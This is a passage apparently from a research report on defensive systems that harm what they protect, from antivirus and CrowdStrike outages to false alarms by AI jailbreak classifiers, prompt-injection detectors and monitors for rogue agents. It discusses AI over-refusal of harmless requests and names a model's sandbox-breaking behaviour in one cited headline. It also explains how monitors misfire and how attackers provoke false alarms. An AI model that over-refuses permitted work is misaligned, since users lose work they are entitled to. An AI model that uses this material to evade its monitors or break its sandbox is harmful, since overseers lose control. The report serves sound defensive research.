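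Two years later, another antivirus company, Sophos, made a mistake that also blocked its own fix. According to the company's notice, reproduced in *Sophos False Positive Warning* (2012), a new detection rule flagged many files that programs use to update themselves, including Sophos's own updater. Sophos issued a correction on the evening of September 19, 2012, but MySysadminTips' *Sophos antivirus false-positive SHH/Updater-B*, an administrator's account, reports that most of the affected systems could no longer download it automatically. In Tullett's *Sophos false positive causes chaos* (2012), Sophos's South African partner estimated that the error had affected 35 percent of the country's Sophos users.

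The damage Sophos did depended on each customer's settings. A reader at a medical facility told the SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks security incidents, that the facility had set Sophos to move or delete suspicious files. Sophos deleted updaters from hundreds of computers. It also deleted a file that the electronic health records program needed, which made the program crash whenever anyone opened it. The reader called this a threat to patient safety. This is one person's comment, not an official finding, but it closely resembles the story of the hospital's scheduling agent. If the facility had set Sophos to block suspicious files without deleting them, the files would still have been there when the correction arrived.

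Some of the damage was hard to see. In a message that the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints posted for its computer users, Sophos warned that some programs might appear to work but fail to update later. Programs that don't update miss security fixes, so the mistake could also leave a computer more exposed to real attacks. Two months later, Toronto Metropolitan University told staff and students in *Update to the Sophos Anti-Virus issue* (2012) that Sophos was still not working on some computers.

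Antivirus companies still make this kind of mistake. On April 30, 2026, an update to Microsoft Defender, Windows' built-in antivirus program, flagged two root certificates as malware, according to the government security notice *Microsoft Defender mistakenly flags DigiCert Root Certificates as malware*. A computer uses root certificates to decide which websites and programs to trust. *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates* (Underhill, 2026) reports that administrators found the certificates missing from some machines. Hanspal (2026), writing for DigiCert, which issued the certificates, said in *Microsoft Defender Incorrectly Flagged DigiCert Root Certificates as Malware* that Defender's next update should restore them automatically. This repair was possible because Defender, unlike Sophos's software, had not interfered with its own updater.

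### A worm built to remove a worm

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone opening it. In August 2003, a worm called Blaster was spreading through a flaw in Windows when somebody released a second worm, Welchia, to remove it. Bekker (2003), in *'White Hat' Worm Tries to Remove Blaster*, called Welchia an apparently misguided attempt to do good. Welchia broke into computers through the same flaw, deleted any copy of Blaster, tried to download and install Microsoft's patch, and restarted the machine.

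Welchia correctly targeted Blaster, but its method of finding more computers to fix overloaded networks. It sent out pings, which are tiny messages that check whether a machine is present at a given address. Pings from one computer are harmless, but if 1,000 infected computers on a network each sent 100 a second, the network would have to carry 100,000 a second. The security company Symantec told ITWeb that the flood had severely disrupted the internal networks of large enterprises and was preventing administrators from cleaning up after Blaster. In *Urgent*, Rowe (2003), a technology manager at Oakland University, reported that it had effectively stopped all traffic there while the university was also dealing with the effects of a power outage. Welchia also shut down the US Navy's unclassified computer system, according to an account published years later by the trade site Smarter MSP.

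Welchia also installed the patch improperly, according to Microsoft's *Virus alert about the Nachi worm* (Nachi is another name for Welchia). Bekker adds that the worm made systems unstable and that it also broke in through an older flaw in Microsoft's web server software, so it reached computers that had never had Blaster.

Welchia was mainly an excessive response, because the threat was real but the worm did a great deal of harm in countering it. It was also a failure of restraint, because no owner had agreed to its use and nobody could recall it. Its author seems to have built in only one limit, an expiry date of January 1, 2004, more than four months after its release.

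Welchia is the closest precedent for defenders that copy themselves, including the "hunter/killer" AI that some people have proposed for pursuing rogue agents. It supports Freitas's preference for defenders that cannot replicate. It doesn't prove that every self-copying defense would cause similar harm, since Welchia's anonymous author probably did little testing, and a careful designer could have limited the number of pings. But fewer pings would have slowed the worm's search and given Blaster more time to spread, so the designer would still have had to choose between speed and harm to the network.

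### Defects in the defender

In two of the best-known recent outages, defensive software broke and took other systems down with it. Neither outage started with mistaken recognition.

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent an update to Falcon, a program that watches for attacks on its customers' computers. The update crashed over 8.5 million Windows machines, according to Vumetric's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* (2024).

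CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a counting error. Falcon compares activity on a computer with patterns that CrowdStrike sends in data files. In February 2024 the company introduced a new type of pattern with 21 fields, but Falcon's code supplied only 20 values. This caused no crashes for months because every pattern of this type had a wildcard, which matches anything, in its 21st field, so Falcon never needed the missing value. On July 19, a new pattern required a particular value there, and Falcon tried to read past the end of its list of 20 values into invalid memory. Because this code ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system, the error crashed the whole computer rather than just Falcon.

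CrowdStrike had tested the new type of pattern, but its automated tests also used a wildcard in the 21st field. A separate program that checks files before release approved the update because it assumed Falcon would supply 21 values. Both checks therefore missed the same fault, as two detectors with correlated errors would.

Falcon had not misclassified anything harmless as a threat, and it would have crashed those computers even with perfect detection. This was an autoimmune failure only in the broad sense that a defense harmed what it was protecting, and it doesn't fit any of the four kinds.

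By July 29, ten days later, the number of Windows machines online with Falcon was about 99 percent of what it had been the week before the update, according to CrowdStrike. That number normally varies by about 1 percent, so the recovery was nearly complete. It took days partly because Falcon loads early in startup, before malware can run. A computer could therefore crash again before receiving the corrected file, and technicians had to repair many machines by hand.

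Cloudflare's outage on November 18, 2025 began with its bot-management system, which scores each request to a website by how likely it is to come from a program. The model that calculates the scores reads a file listing the traits it considers. That morning, engineers changed the permissions on a database, and the query that builds the file began to return duplicate entries. The file normally listed about 60 traits, and the software had room for 200. When the duplicates pushed the file past that limit, the software that routes Cloudflare's traffic failed, and visitors to its customers' websites saw error pages.

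Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours. For part of that time, the engineers suspected an attack, because the network kept recovering and failing again and Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, happened to go down as well. The network was fluctuating because the database alternated between producing good files and bad ones. Many customers couldn't log in to change their settings, because the login page relied on a Cloudflare test for telling people from bots, which had also failed.

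On an older version of the routing software, the outage looked more like misidentification. That version kept running but gave every request a score of zero. Websites with rules to block bots would have turned away many legitimate visitors, because those rules treated zero as grounds for blocking. The model had produced no usable score, so it had not judged these visitors to be bots.

### Automated enforcement in 2026

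There seems to be no well-documented case from 2026 in which an autonomous AI security tool cut off legitimate systems. The closest case was caused by automated rules at Railway, a company that hosts its customers' programs.

*Incident Report* (Over, 2026) describes a February 11 outage at Railway caused by rules its engineers had written to stop a new kind of fraud. The rules were too broad and matched some ordinary programs, including databases. The enforcement system shut these programs down and prevented them from restarting. About 3 percent of the programs on Railway became unreachable. Engineers noticed 14 minutes after the rules went live and withdrew them nine minutes later, but restoring all the programs took another three and a half hours. During that time, Railway's dashboard still listed some of the stopped programs as active, so customers could not reliably tell what was broken.

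Railway had taken precautions that McAfee and Sophos apparently had not. Its engineers tried the rules on test servers and then did a dry run on the real ones, in which the system identified targets without stopping them. Over writes that the dry run identified abuse accurately, but doesn't explain why the live system behaved differently. The dry run may have been too short to reveal the problem, since the live rollout began only two hours after it and one of Railway's remedies is to observe new rules for longer.

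Three months later, on May 19, an automated action by Google Cloud wrongly suspended Railway's own account along with many others, according to *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026). Railway got its account back about ten minutes after finding the cause, but the outage lasted around eight hours because Google's disks, machines and network connections each had to be restored separately. The outage also spread to Railway's servers elsewhere, which depended on a service at Google to direct their traffic. As Railway's systems came back, they sent so many requests to GitHub, a site where programmers store code, that an automated safeguard there began limiting them, which blocked some logins and new software.

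InfoQ (2026) notes that Google gave no public explanation for the suspension. It might have been a security measure or a billing issue, so it may not be an example of misidentification. The case still shows that a quick reversal can help very little. If the hospital's defense deleted the scheduling agent and restored it ten minutes later, the staff might still spend the day working out which of the agent's bookings had gone through.

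In November 2026, outages hit several large US banks and an internal communications system at the National Security Agency. Officials ruled out a coordinated cyberattack. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked the outages to botched patches for flaws that AI tools had found (Forlini, 2026, *'A failure of implementation'*). *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the banks and the agency gave the same explanation. Microsoft alone fixed more than 1,200 flaws that month, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (The Straits Times, 2026).

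People installed the patches that caused these outages, so no autonomous defense was at fault. The outages are more useful as evidence about human approval, which is often the first safeguard people suggest for an automated defense. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, told Forlini that the person approving a patch "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches". An approver in that position is a weak check, especially with hundreds of patches waiting. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, a nonprofit, compared the disruption to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is better than letting it collapse. Whether he is right depends on how many attacks the patches prevented, and nobody has published an estimate.

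### Why small mistakes did so much damage

| Case | Kind of failure | How it reached many systems | What slowed the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAfee, 2010 | Misidentification | A routine update to customers | Computers lost their network connection |
| Sophos, 2012 | Misidentification | A routine update to customers | Sophos had disabled its own updater |
| Welchia, 2003 | Excessive response and failure of restraint | It copied itself | Its traffic clogged the networks |
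| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Defect in the defender | A routine update to customers | Computers could crash again on startup |
| Cloudflare, 2025 | Defect in the defender | A file sent to its whole network | Engineers suspected an attack |
| Railway, February 2026 | Misidentification | New rules across its servers | A rush of restarts slowed the platform |

None of these cases is a clear example of a provoked false alarm. McAfee's comes closest, if W32/Wecorl.a resembled svchost.exe so closely that a loose virus definition matched both. The table includes no attackers, but this is weak evidence that such attacks haven't happened, because an attacker who triggered one of these failures on purpose would have had good reason to keep quiet.

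All six defenders could stop programs or traffic without approval, and they needed that power to do their job. Falcon runs in the kernel so that it can see almost everything on the computer and block malware before it starts, but running there also meant that the computer crashed when Falcon misread a list. Reducing a defense's privileges would make its mistakes less harmful but would also make it easier to evade.

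McAfee's update disabled only Windows XP with Service Pack 3, and CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* confirms that computers running Linux or macOS don't use the faulty file and were unaffected. An organization with a mixture of systems would have kept some of them running. Few organizations can afford to duplicate every system, but a hospital could at least keep its emergency records on a machine that uses different security software from the rest.

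The weakness in the repair channel is probably the easiest of these to fix. Sophos needed its updater to deliver the correction, and Cloudflare's customers needed a working bot test to log in. A hospital that relies on an AI agent to install updates should either prevent its defense from deleting that agent or keep another way to install updates.

These conditions are plausible causes of large failures, but we can't tell from the cases how much each one adds to the risk. Millions of updates are installed automatically, with high privileges, on identical machines and do no harm. To measure the effect of any one condition, researchers would have to compare the failures with a sample of those harmless updates.

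### Remedies and the evidence for them

In a staged rollout, an update goes to a few machines first and reaches more only if those stay healthy. CrowdStrike adopted staged rollouts for its detection patterns after its July 2024 update crashed 8.5 million machines, and it now lets customers choose when and where to receive the patterns. If CrowdStrike had sent the July update to 1 percent of those machines first and stopped there, the update would have disabled about 85,000.

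Staging suits faults that appear quickly, such as crashes. It would help much less with a defense that misjudges the scheduling agent only on nights when a surgeon falls ill, because the first group of hospitals might go weeks without such a night. It is also unclear whether staging helped Railway. Over writes that the false positives affected under 3 percent of Railway's servers during a staged rollout, but also that engineers noticed the problem after the rollout was complete. If so, staging may not have limited the damage at all, and 3 percent may be the share of programs that the rules matched.

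Staging also delays new rules. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare had both deliberately sent out detection data quickly, because attackers change their methods quickly. While a new rule waits at the first stage, a rogue agent that copies itself can keep multiplying. The pressure for speed is growing. In December 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA called for faster containment of intrusions by AI agents (Eddy, 2026, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*). A partial answer is to stage only new rules, so that a defense can still act within seconds under rules that have already passed every stage.

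A protected list names things that a defense may never remove. Railway promised safeguards of this kind for common types of program, and a list of essential Windows files could have saved svchost.exe. But attackers can exploit such lists. Welchia hid in a file called dllhost.exe, which is also the name of a genuine Windows file, so a list that checked only names would have shielded the worm. Checking contents would have told the two files apart, since the genuine one is under 6,000 bytes and Welchia's was usually over 10,000. That wouldn't be enough for AI agents, whose code may not change when they go rogue. A hospital might instead forbid its defense to delete an agent but still let the defense pause it.

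Rollback means returning to an earlier version that worked. Cloudflare's engineers took about two hours to identify the bot-management file as the cause, and another 50 minutes or so to stop the faulty files and confirm that an old one worked. Six minutes later, the old file was in place across the network and most traffic was flowing again. Rollback is less effective once a defense has acted on a bad rule. Railway withdrew its rules within minutes, but this did not restart the databases that the rules had stopped.

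Cloudflare has since combined several of these remedies in a program called Code Orange: Fail Small, which it reported complete in May 2026. Most changes to its settings now go out gradually, and the system reverses them automatically if traffic suffers. Staff have backup routes into 18 important services in case Cloudflare's own login tools fail, and more than 200 employees practised using these routes in April. If the bot-management system receives a file it can't read, it keeps using the old one, and if there is no old one, it lets the traffic through. Letting traffic through makes sense for a bot filter, since a few unwanted bots do less harm than a website that is down. But a defense against rogue AI agents that did the same would give a rogue agent a reason to crash the detector.

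Cloudflare states that this work would have prevented its November outage and another on December 5, 2025. The claim is believable for those particular faults, but it is the company's retrospective judgment, not a test result. Cloudflare (2026) also traces an outage on February 20, 2026 to a change in the same program that was meant to replace a risky manual step with a safer automatic one. Better evidence would compare the number of faulty changes the new system caught early with the number it missed. Cloudflare reports that one of its services had more than 50 staged releases in one week, but not how many it had to reverse.

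## Controlled tests of false alarms in AI screening systems

Post-mortems rarely include the number of harmless cases a defense handled correctly before it failed. In a controlled test, researchers can measure this by running cases they already know to be harmless through the defense and counting how many it flags. Since 2025, researchers and AI companies have published many such tests of systems that screen what AI models read, write and do.

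Most of these systems use a classifier, a model trained on labelled examples to tell harmful text from harmless text. The classifier gives each text a score, often between 0 and 1, and the system acts when the score passes a threshold. A guard model is a language model that does the same job. Either can check a user's prompt, the main model's answer, the documents and tool results an agent reads, or the actions an agent proposes to take. The hospital's scheduling agent might face all four checks while rebooking one operation, and a false alarm at any of them could stop the rebooking.

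The measured false positive rate depends heavily on which harmless cases the researchers pick. They can use ordinary traffic to measure how often a defense interferes with typical users, or harmless cases built to look suspicious to find where it is most likely to raise false alarms. For agents, researchers can also count the tasks an agent fails to finish because of the defense.

### Refusals in ordinary traffic

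The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Its constitutional classifiers screen for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They are meant to stop jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Developers write a "constitution" of rules, and a language model uses it to generate training examples for the classifiers. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the example that Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemical weapons agents.

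In early tests, Anthropic's screening system refused too many harmless users. TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system* reports that the company admitted to "impractically high refusal rates". In automated tests, an improved version in 2025 cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent, according to Anthropic, and it raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. NeuronFeed, a news digest, puts the sample at 5,000 conversations, which would make the increase about 19 conversations. The increase was not statistically significant, so it could have been due to chance.

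The next version had a much larger test. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with two stages. The first is a probe, a tiny classifier that takes as input the numbers the main model computes while it writes, and it screens everything. If the probe's score is high, a second classifier that needs more compute also checks the conversation, and the system combines the two scores in nearly equal parts. A false alarm from the probe therefore usually leads only to a check by the second classifier.

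Because the system checks an answer while the model is still writing it, one mistaken flag cuts off the rest of the answer. The researchers trained the probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens (words or parts of words) so that a single odd word would not set it off. They also found that the probe's scores correlated less with the second classifier's scores than two ordinary classifiers' scores did with each other. Lower correlation makes a second detector more useful, but they measured it on jailbreak attempts, so the result suggests that the two stages miss different attacks, not that they raise different false alarms.

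From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, Cunningham and colleagues ran the system in the background on real traffic to the model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5 percent of the traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05 percent of queries, or one in 2,000. The table compares the system with three other versions.

| System | Production queries refused, per 100,000 | Serious weaknesses that testers found, per million attempts |
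|---|---|---|
| Last generation, which checks prompts and answers separately | 73 | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and answer together | 38 | 8.9 |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 36 | 8.8 |
| Final system, with the probe | 50 | 5.1 |

All three newer versions refused less often than the previous generation and were also harder to break. Changing the threshold alone could not have done both, so the detectors must have improved. The figures in the last column are imprecise because they are based on 13, 2, 5 and 1 discoveries respectively.

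Anthropic describes the result as an 87 percent drop in refusals, from 0.38 to 0.05 percent. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the 0.38 percent is the increase in refusals over an unguarded model, measured in a small sample. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the last-generation system refused 0.073 percent of queries, and the drop from that figure is about a third. The 0.05 percent also includes correct refusals. Since nearly all queries are presumably harmless, the false positive rate is at most roughly 0.05 percent and could be a good deal lower.

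Refusal rates vary even across ordinary traffic. At a threshold set to refuse 0.1 percent of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the exchange classifier refused only 0.038 percent of Anthropic's production queries.

The average also hides large differences between users. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which introduced the method, reports that the classifiers flagged 1.5 percent of harmless chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad exam for AI models, but 26 percent of those from GPQA, a much harder exam written by experts. In the same paper, larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of protection. The high rate was therefore probably due to the classifier's limited grasp of chemistry, not to an unavoidable conflict between safety and access.

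### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

Some false positives are deliberate. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it blocked almost all biology queries. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company expected this to frustrate legitimate users but thought that misuse could be catastrophic and that waiting for a more precise classifier would delay the release by weeks or months. Anthropic's classifiers have a "safety margin", a band of requests that are very likely harmless but that the system blocks anyway, in line with Nesse's smoke detector principle.

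When the classifier blocked a request, the user received an answer from Claude Opus 5, a model with weaker biological abilities, so each false alarm did less harm than an outright refusal would have. A defense against rogue AI agents could similarly reduce a suspect agent's permissions instead of deleting it.

In August 2026, after rewriting the rules and retraining the classifier, Anthropic reported about 85 percent fewer biology interventions in its tests. In July, it had introduced a stricter cybersecurity classifier that flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Fable 5.1 reversed this in September, when Anthropic promised users of its programming tool about 60 percent fewer interventions per session from the cyber safeguards in *Made with Fable 5.1*. In November, early testing of Fable 5.2 showed about 55 percent fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1, including 60 percent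 fewer in cybersecurity and 40 percent fewer in biology, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). Anthropic says the protection is as strong as before.

These are large improvements, but they are all relative. A 60 percent cut could take the false positive rate from 10 percent to 4 percent or from 0.1 percent to 0.04 percent. Part of the decline came from a change in what the company allows. Fable 5.1 is allowed to search software for vulnerabilities, which Fable 5 was not, so some requests that were once correctly blocked are now permitted.

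The safety margin can also grow again. Anthropic chose a wider one for Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards because the model was more capable of cyberattacks. That fits the cost formula, which justifies acting on weaker evidence when a missed attack would do more harm. If the same reasoning applies to defenses against rogue AI, legitimate agents could face more false alarms as AI becomes more capable, unless detectors improve at least as fast.

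### Harmless prompts that look dangerous

Tests on ordinary traffic contain few hard cases, so researchers also write harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. XSTest, from 2023, includes questions such as how to kill a Python process, that is, stop a program. OR-Bench later did the same on a much larger scale. Both are now too easy for the best models and no longer reveal much difference between models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), which gave six models 7,664 prompts, most of them harmless, from ten public test sets, describes the older over-refusal sets as close to saturated.

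That study distinguished blocks by the companies' separate classifiers from refusals by the models. The distinction matters because a classifier may block some XSTest questions even when the model would answer all of them.

Newer test sets are harder or more specialized. Researchers now often use one of them, FalseReject, alongside XSTest, but the two score answers differently, so their rates can't be compared directly. In *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026), a safe partial answer to a harmless question counts as a success on FalseReject, while a partial refusal counts as an error on XSTest. *AOR-Bench* (2026), which tests models that work with sound, found that Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8 percent of harmless requests that seemed harmful. Refusals fell for every model when the researchers added a written description of the background, so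 missing context explains much of the problem.

*BioFirewall* (2026) tested Claude models on biological sequences, some from toxins and some harmless.

| Model | Toxins refused | Harmless sequences refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

Opus 4.8 refused almost as many toxins as Sonnet 5, with about a sixth as many false alarms. Haiku 4.5 had the lowest false positive rate in the table but let every toxin through, which shows why a false positive rate means little without the sensitivity.

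*0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) tested two text-only guards on requests embedded in images. The guards blocked none of 100 harmful requests and none of 200 harmless ones, because they received no readable text. When the requests arrived as text, the guards' block rates were 87 and 80 percentage points higher for harmful requests than for ordinary harmless ones. The guards performed similarly in that comparison, but when the harmless requests were chosen to be difficult, the gap shrank to 22 points for one guard and 71 for the other.

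Similar tests exist for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in something an AI system reads, such as an email telling it to forward private files. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) describes NotInject as an early test set built around the observation that harmless text can contain words typical of such attacks. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) is a broader successor. One of its detectors, based on the small language model DistilBERT, flagged 46 to 48 percent of the difficult harmless prompts at a threshold of 0.5. Two people who labelled the prompts without seeing the original labels confirmed that they were harmless.

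Raising the threshold would not have cleared these prompts, because the detectors had learned the wrong boundary between harmless prompts and attacks and scored these prompts as confidently as real attacks. *PromptSleuth* (2025) found that, on the paper's hardest material, a group of defenses flagged 83 to 90 percent of harmless prompts and missed 31 to 38 percent of attacks.

### One mistake can stop a whole task

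An agent reads many tool results during a task, and a false alarm about any of them can end the task. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, measured how often this happens with 15 prompt-injection detectors. Two benchmarks of simulated work, AgentDojo and τ-bench, supply the correct tool calls for each task. Liu ran those calls with no attacker present, so every result was known to be harmless. AgentDojo produced 339 results from 97 tasks, and τ-bench produced 1,533 from 675. The table shows five of the detectors at their default thresholds.

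| Detector | AgentDojo results flagged | AgentDojo tasks stopped | τ-bench results flagged | τ-bench tasks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% | 80.3% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% | 20.9% |
| ProtectAI v1 | 3.5% | 12.4% | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0% | 0% | 0.7% | 1.6% |

Many of the flagged results were completely mundane. PIGuard gave its highest possible score to a message confirming that a password had been updated.

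AgentDojo tasks average about 3.5 tool results. If false alarms were independent, a rate of 3.5 percent per result would stop about 12 percent of tasks, which is what Liu found for ProtectAI v1. On τ-bench the same calculation predicts that ProtectAI v2 would stop about 92 percent of tasks, but it stopped 80 percent, probably because its false alarms clustered in certain tasks.

Real agents often work on much longer tasks. At 0.6 percent per result, a task with 200 tool results would have about a 70 percent chance of at least one false alarm, again assuming independence. A detector that performs well in a short benchmark could therefore stop most of the hospital's long jobs.

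The share of people wrongly refused can be much higher than the share of requests wrongly refused. Suppose a classifier wrongly refuses 0.05 percent of harmless requests. Someone who makes ten harmless requests a day for 250 working days a year makes 2,500 and can expect 1.25 wrongful refusals. If errors fell randomly across requests, 71 percent of such people would have at least one. In practice, a chemist might have dozens and a lawyer none, even with the same overall rate per request.

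Liu's comparison also suggests choosing a detector by its results on agent benchmarks rather than on ordinary prose. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5 percent of web pages and 1.2 percent of emails, despite its high false alarm rate on tool results. Detectors that raised many false alarms on AgentDojo, however, tended to do so on τ-bench too. Horizon-Labs, whose developers trained it on material that resembles what agents read, had almost no false alarms. With thresholds set to allow false alarms on 1 percent of harmless results, it still caught 82 percent of the attacks in AgentDojo and all of those in τ-bench. On these tasks, at least, a detector could catch most attacks while raising few false alarms.

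Small changes in how the input was presented also affected false positive rates. One detector, Sheltron, accepts a label for a text's source. When Liu labelled the τ-bench results as tool results instead of "other", Sheltron's false positive rate fell from 86 percent to 4 percent. Then adding the user's original request raised it back up to 70 percent. Sheltron's developers had not documented this use, so the model may not have been trained on such input.

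Both benchmarks are simulations with tidy data, and Liu warns that rates will differ on real web pages and long documents. *LongPIBench* (2026) supports this warning. Prompt Guard 2, which flagged almost nothing in Liu's test, flagged 75 percent of harmless inputs when the task was reviewing papers, 41 percent when it was screening résumés and 95 percent when it was summarizing email. One possible reason is that the detector is meant to process long texts in segments, and Liu's test used the highest segment score. If *LongPIBench* did the same, each segment of a long document was another chance for a false alarm. Three other detectors flagged every harmless input in the paper-reviewing task, and two flagged none but missed every attack.

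### What false alarms cost in finished work

The number of tasks a defense stops is only a proxy for the harm it does, because the agent might have failed some of them anyway. A better test compares the same agent with and without the defense.

Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 come close to a controlled test of false alarms, because Fable is the same model as Mythos with stricter safeguards. Mythos scored 60.9 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of difficult technical tasks, and Fable scored 55.8 percent. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a post on a personal blog, quotes a footnote in which Anthropic attributes the gap to interventions by an earlier, less precise version of its cyber safeguards. According to the post, the tasks involve subjects such as physics simulation and formal proofs, not cyberattacks. If that is right, the safeguards prevented the model from completing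 about one in twelve of the tasks it could otherwise have done, though this estimate is rough because each score has a standard error of about two points. A weaker Claude model took over the affected tasks and may have finished some of them, so the loss could have been larger if the safeguards had simply stopped the work.

*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) made a similar comparison for agents that perceive and act in physical surroundings. Without a guard, the agent completed 61.9 percent of safe tasks. When Llama Guard checked at the stage where the agent takes in its surroundings, it raised false alarms on 2.7 percent of tasks, and completion fell to 59.2 percent. When EMBGuard checked the agent's detailed plan, it raised false alarms on 26.8 percent, and completion fell to 45.2 percent. Both guards made more mistakes when they checked plans, plausibly because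 a list of physical actions looks more dangerous out of context.

Showing EMBGuard the agent's camera image along with the plan reduced its false alarm rate to 18.1 percent and raised the completion rate to 50.7 percent. But the extra information seems to have made signs of danger less prominent in general, which also lets attacks through.

### Guards that judge what agents do

A counter-rogue defense would mostly have to judge actions. *Parallax* (2026) tested such a system on 50 legitimate actions from ordinary software development, such as writing files and sending email. The system blocked none by default and 18 at its maximum security setting. A classifier trained on the wording of prompt injections, not agent actions, produced 14 of those 18 errors, all with complete confidence. The default setting avoided these errors by sending the action types that the classifier misjudged to a different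 evaluator. The zero is encouraging but imprecise, because a system with a true false positive rate of 6 percent would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of blocking none of the 50 actions.

Guards often apply many rules at once, and each rule is another source of error. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) has models score each action against 23 rules and counts an unnecessary interruption if any rule wrongly scores 0.5 or more. If each rule had a false positive rate of 0.5 percent and their errors were independent, the guard would interrupt about 11 percent of clean actions. In the paper's tests, stating the boundaries of each policy explicitly improved detection and reduced false alarms, and it takes less work than building a new detector.

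False alarms can also arise between two components that each work as intended. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a gate approves an agent's actions and a sandbox, a restricted environment, carries them out. The gate wrongly denied none of 54 harmless tasks, but the sandbox refused six that the gate could allow, because the two had different lists of folders where the agent could write. The system let through 9 of 117 attempts to get around its rules. Without the system, Claude Opus 5 failed to carry out 1 of 30 harmless tasks and let through 53 of 59 such attempts. Because the samples differ, these results show the direction of the tradeoff between false alarms and missed attempts better than its size.

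*StepShield* (2026) is the closest of these tests to a counter-rogue defense, because it evaluates systems that watch for rogue agents. A language model acting as a judge caught 95.4 percent of rogue cases and flagged 5.6 percent of harmless ones. Since 8.1 percent of the test cases were rogue, about 60 percent of the judge's alarms were correct. A guard that looked for fixed patterns caught 86 percent of rogue cases but also flagged 78 percent of harmless ones, so about 9 percent of its alarms were correct.

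The paper treats 8.1 percent, or about one rogue case in 12, as a realistic base rate. But at the earlier example's base rate of one in 10,000, less than 0.2 percent of the same judge's alarms would be correct. Deleting every flagged agent would then make sense only if missing a rogue did hundreds of times as much harm as wrongly deleting an agent.

These tests measure sensitivity only on misbehavior that researchers have staged or collected, not on a real population of rogue agents, and an agent that was trying to hide might behave quite differently. Measuring false positive rates requires only harmless agents, but the tests do not measure how many of them a defense would flag during an outbreak. Harmless agents would also behave unusually then, as they restored files, moved work to other machines and asked for emergency permissions.

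### When the comparison sample is wrong

A published false positive rate can mislead even if the researchers counted correctly. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) tests a detector meant to notice when an attacker has planted false information in an agent's memory. An earlier version of the paper measured false alarms on sessions where an attack was present but had failed to steal anything. The researchers then tried the detector on 4,160 ordinary sessions, in which an agent looked up some facts and sent a status email, and it flagged 41.2 percent of them.

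In effect, the detector flagged any agent that consulted its memory before sending an email. Only some models did this routinely, so the false positive rate depended on which model the agent used. A hospital that changed the model behind its scheduling agent could go from almost no false alarms to constant ones, even though the defense and the agent's job stayed the same.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude rates the safety of each conversation after responding. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1 percent. Because the reference is another classifier, a harmless conversation that both flag by mistake would count as a correct detection. Mistakes have milder consequences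 here, however, because the method assigns priorities for human review.

### Attackers who set off the alarm

All the false alarms described so far were accidental, but an attacker can also provoke them. Yudkowsky worried that this could happen with nanotechnology shields, and Epstein-Barr virus may provoke the immune system in this way in multiple sclerosis.

The classic experiments concern systems that researchers built to describe computer worms automatically, because worms spread faster than people could describe them. Such a system collects suspicious traffic, finds a sequence of bytes that the samples share, and blocks any traffic containing it. Chung and Mok (2006), in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, showed that an attacker could make such a system block legitimate traffic by sending suspicious-looking traffic that contains something common in legitimate traffic.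 *Paper 4* (2007), a reader's summary of the work, attributes the weakness partly to the use of different methods for detecting an attack and for describing it. The system may correctly detect suspicious traffic but describe the wrong part of it.

An obvious countermeasure is to compare each new description with a stored sample of normal traffic and discard any that match, which is essentially negative selection. In a follow-up paper, Chung and Mok argued that this does not solve the problem for traffic with certain common characteristics, and devised two more advanced attacks that evade it. They also proposed measuring the damage with a version of PageRank, a method that ranks web pages by the links leading to them. By that measure, a few false alarms can do a lot of harm if they block pages that many others link to.

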